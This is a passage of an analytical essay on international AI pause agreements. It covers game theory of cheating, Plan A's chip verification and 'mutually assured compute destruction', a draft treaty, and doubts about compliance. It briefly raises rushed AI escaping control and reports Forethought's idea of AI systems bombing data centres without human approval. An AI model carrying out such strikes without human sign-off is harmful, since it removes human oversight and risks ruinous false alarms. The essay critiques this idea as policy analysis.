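Both countries know that they will train in the eighth quarter whatever happens in the seventh. Neither can expect a later reward for pausing in the seventh quarter, so both train then too. The same reasoning applies to the sixth quarter, and so on back to the first. The pause fails immediately, and each country ends up with 8 points instead of the 24 it would have had if both had kept to the pause.

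In laboratory experiments with games like this, real people are less ruthless, and often cooperate for many rounds before they start cheating near the end. If the same pattern held in an AI pause, the temptation to cheat would still be greatest in the final months, when testers were making their last preparations.

The unravelling depends on assumptions that a good agreement could change:

- **Verification and penalties.** Training secretly gains a country at most 2 points in a quarter. If the expected penalty is larger than that, keeping to the pause is always better, even in the last quarter. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 2.5 points. With a 20 per cent chance, it has to be more than 10. The penalty must also outlast the pause, because otherwise nobody would pay for cheating at the very end.
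- **An agreement that continues.** Suppose that neither country knows which quarter will be the last, that the chance of another one is always *d*, and that if either cheats, cooperation ends for good. Keeping to the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) points on average, and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to it is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. Cooperation can then last, although it will still fail if each country expects the other to cheat.
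- **Fear of the AI itself.** If both governments think that a rushed AI system might escape their control, training alone may be worth only 2 points instead of 5. Each country then prefers to wait as long as it believes that the other is waiting, even in the last quarter. If it stops believing this, it will train, because 1 point is better than none.

A known end date makes it easier to prepare but harder to cooperate than an uncertain one would. Governments could get some of the benefits of each by fixing the date when larger training runs may resume and keeping the agreement's inspections and penalties in force afterwards.

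### What rivals can arrange beforehand

A known date also lets rivals settle in advance what they would otherwise have to negotiate in the middle of a race. They can agree who will train first, or that everyone will start on the same day with runs of the same size. They can hire testers together and stagger the dates when the testers will receive models. They can also promise each other's security agencies early access to new models.

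These arrangements would reduce the reward for starting early. A country that can see its rival's data centres, and knows it will get the same test results, has less reason to fear falling behind. If a court ruling or a diplomatic crisis ended the pause suddenly, rivals would have to agree on these arrangements after training had resumed, when one might already be ahead.

### Plan A and its moving ceiling

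Plan A is the most detailed attempt so far to arrange such things. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A mainly slows AI research done by AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the scenario has two full pauses. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while the countries set up inspections. Capability then rises under a ceiling that both countries raise together at the same rate. The second pause comes in the 2030s, when AI has reached the level of top human experts and its developers could not safely control anything stronger.

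The second pause does not have to end in 2040. In the scenario, researchers have solved alignment by roughly then, but if they have not, the pause can continue. Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI advisers said that they needed it. A planned end would therefore depend on solving alignment, and people could see the end approaching by following the research.

To verify the deal, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and find existing ones through customer records and the high power use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The countries would move the chips they found to licensed sites open to each other's auditors, and install monitoring devices that need another year or two of development. Until the devices were ready, inspectors could check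 by hand that the chips were cold and switched off.

Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish their research activity as it happens. If auditors came only once a month, a company could do something dangerous between visits. Continuous publication would let rival companies and foreign governments notice such activity almost at once. It would also raise the chance of detection in the worked example, at least for the chips the inspectors had found.

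A country could still hide the other 1.5 per cent. The project calculates that a secret programme with so few chips would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo adds that if a hidden programme could reach superintelligence in two years, the main companies could probably do it in a few months, so the world would need a deal even more urgently. That is a good argument for making a deal, but it doesn't make one more likely to last.

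### If Plan A collapsed

To address the very fast jump that could follow a collapse, Plan A proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's new data centres. Each country's chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other country. Each country would also build its new data centres where its rival could reach them, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

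If the countries carried out this threat, computing power would fall to roughly its level before the deal, which would remove most of the hardware part of the jump. Kokotajlo thinks the world would be no worse off than without the deal, and perhaps better off, since researchers would have had years to learn about AI safety. The AI Futures Project calls the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

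Forethought doubts that either country would punish the other for cheating under Plan A. The cheat would destroy the punisher's data centres in return, and fear of this would discourage punishment, just as fear of retaliation discourages attacks in a nuclear standoff. To stop the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the punisher would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and would lose its own. Both countries could lose most of their physical economies. If a government hesitated for a few days, the intelligence explosion might finish before it acted.

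In the worked example, even an enormous penalty won't deter cheating if nobody expects it to be carried out. A penalty of 50 points with a 3 per cent chance of being carried out has an expected cost of 1.5 points, less than the 2 points that a country can gain by cheating. Forethought suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

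False alarms and disputes are quite likely. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect incoming missiles. Nobody has an equally clear signal that a rival's AI research has become dangerous. Governments would depend on experts who often disagree, and the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before someone destroys the data centres. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that alarms American officials, and the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be significantly better than none. That may be true, but the deal could still collapse over an ambiguous experiment, with very little warning.

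Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might fail. He describes a new American president who favours AI and takes office after some real progress on alignment. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments are unconvinced but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, because people would have had several more years to study the problem.

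Forethought may have overestimated how fast the jump would be. A commenter on its critique pointed out that some research takes a fixed time however many chips are available. If researchers have to wait a week to see whether something worked, a hundred times as much computing power won't shorten the wait. This would slow the jump, but nobody has estimated by how much.

Forethought would rather limit what builds up during a pause, and leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first while letting algorithms improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, developers would still have to build the data centres, which takes years. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also wants spare computing power in case the safest methods need ten times as much. For the narrower problem of a pause that ends suddenly, Forethought's version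 seems better, since governments would not have to carry out a ruinous threat to keep the capability jump small.

Plan A puts the chance that governments will adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo cites a chance of about 15 per cent that it would end in total catastrophe even if they did. His biggest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous model because they wrongly think it is safe, and his second is that the plan will collapse. Everyone could see the approval coming, perhaps with a date made public months in advance, but that would not help if the regulators had misjudged the model.

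### A treaty without an end date

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs down to a hundredth of that size, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban would limit the store of unused algorithms, which Plan A would let companies develop. Developers could still run existing AI, and factories could still make chips under supervision, so some hardware overhang would remain.

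The treaty has no expiry date, so cooperation could not unravel from a known last round. Under the proposal, governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a cautious international project was ready to build stronger AI. Members would review the treaty every three years. People would therefore see a planned end coming well in advance, though nobody could name the year today.

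A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or permanently disable its large collections of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. On paper, then, other countries would have a year's warning, and the country that left would be unable to take advantage of the overhang.

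The threat of sanctions might work against a small country, though North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb despite it. The AI treaty would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China. They would be the first members of its governing council, and if one refused to hand over its chips, only the other would be strong enough to make it comply.

Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might need ten years or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they acknowledge that keeping the chips could allow a quick breakout. They also expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty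 and building superintelligence themselves. Abandoning it for that reason would be the sudden, frightened ending on Stein-Perlman's list, which the treaty could postpone but not rule out.

A discovery could end the pause with even less warning. If algorithms improved threefold every year, inspectors could see their limits becoming too loose and tighten them. But the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could suddenly let someone train dangerous AI on chips inspectors were not watching.

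### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replies to Amodei's argument that pausing AI is neither possible nor desirable. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a treaty, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

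Such a pause would end when the talks succeeded or failed, and nobody could know that date in advance. The slow restart is meant to limit the jump, but the Americans could go only as slowly as their lead over China allowed. Most estimates put that lead at months, and it would shrink during the talks. If the talks failed late, American developers might have no lead left, and so no time to be cautious. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, so talks at least seem possible.

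Lifland also estimates that the 60- to 90-day waits Amodei proposes would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. By the same estimates, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. The company would then lose only 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, a catch-up share of about 94 per cent. Much of that share is progress that never stopped, because the company's other research continues during the delay. The estimate comes from a model, not observation, but it suggests that a narrow pause can delay developers very little.

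### Would anyone wait for the date?

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that a pause would not hold for long. It reports an online chat with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, and its author admits that the conversation was not rigorous. antra doubts that governments could regulate the training of new AI for more than three or four years before someone broke the rules, because the reward for cheating would be enormous. A country gains little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about, but it could secretly use a stronger AI system every day.

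antra also believes that there are already a great many untracked chips, and that the threat of regulation would scatter more of them through the black market. This conflicts with Plan A's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent. Nobody has tested either claim. Kokotajlo accepts that smuggling is a problem, because China cannot prove that it is keeping a deal if it does not know where its own chips are.

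Like Barnett, antra expects politicians to find it almost impossible to lift a pause, and concludes that people who want stronger AI have no reason to wait for an official end they can foresee will never come. The post's author, who had supported a pause, became warier of the idea but still thought that Plan A could work if governments settled the details well in advance. A restart date that people believed in would remove one of the reasons antra gives for cheating, since anyone willing to wait would know how long the wait was, but cheaters would still gain by starting three months early.
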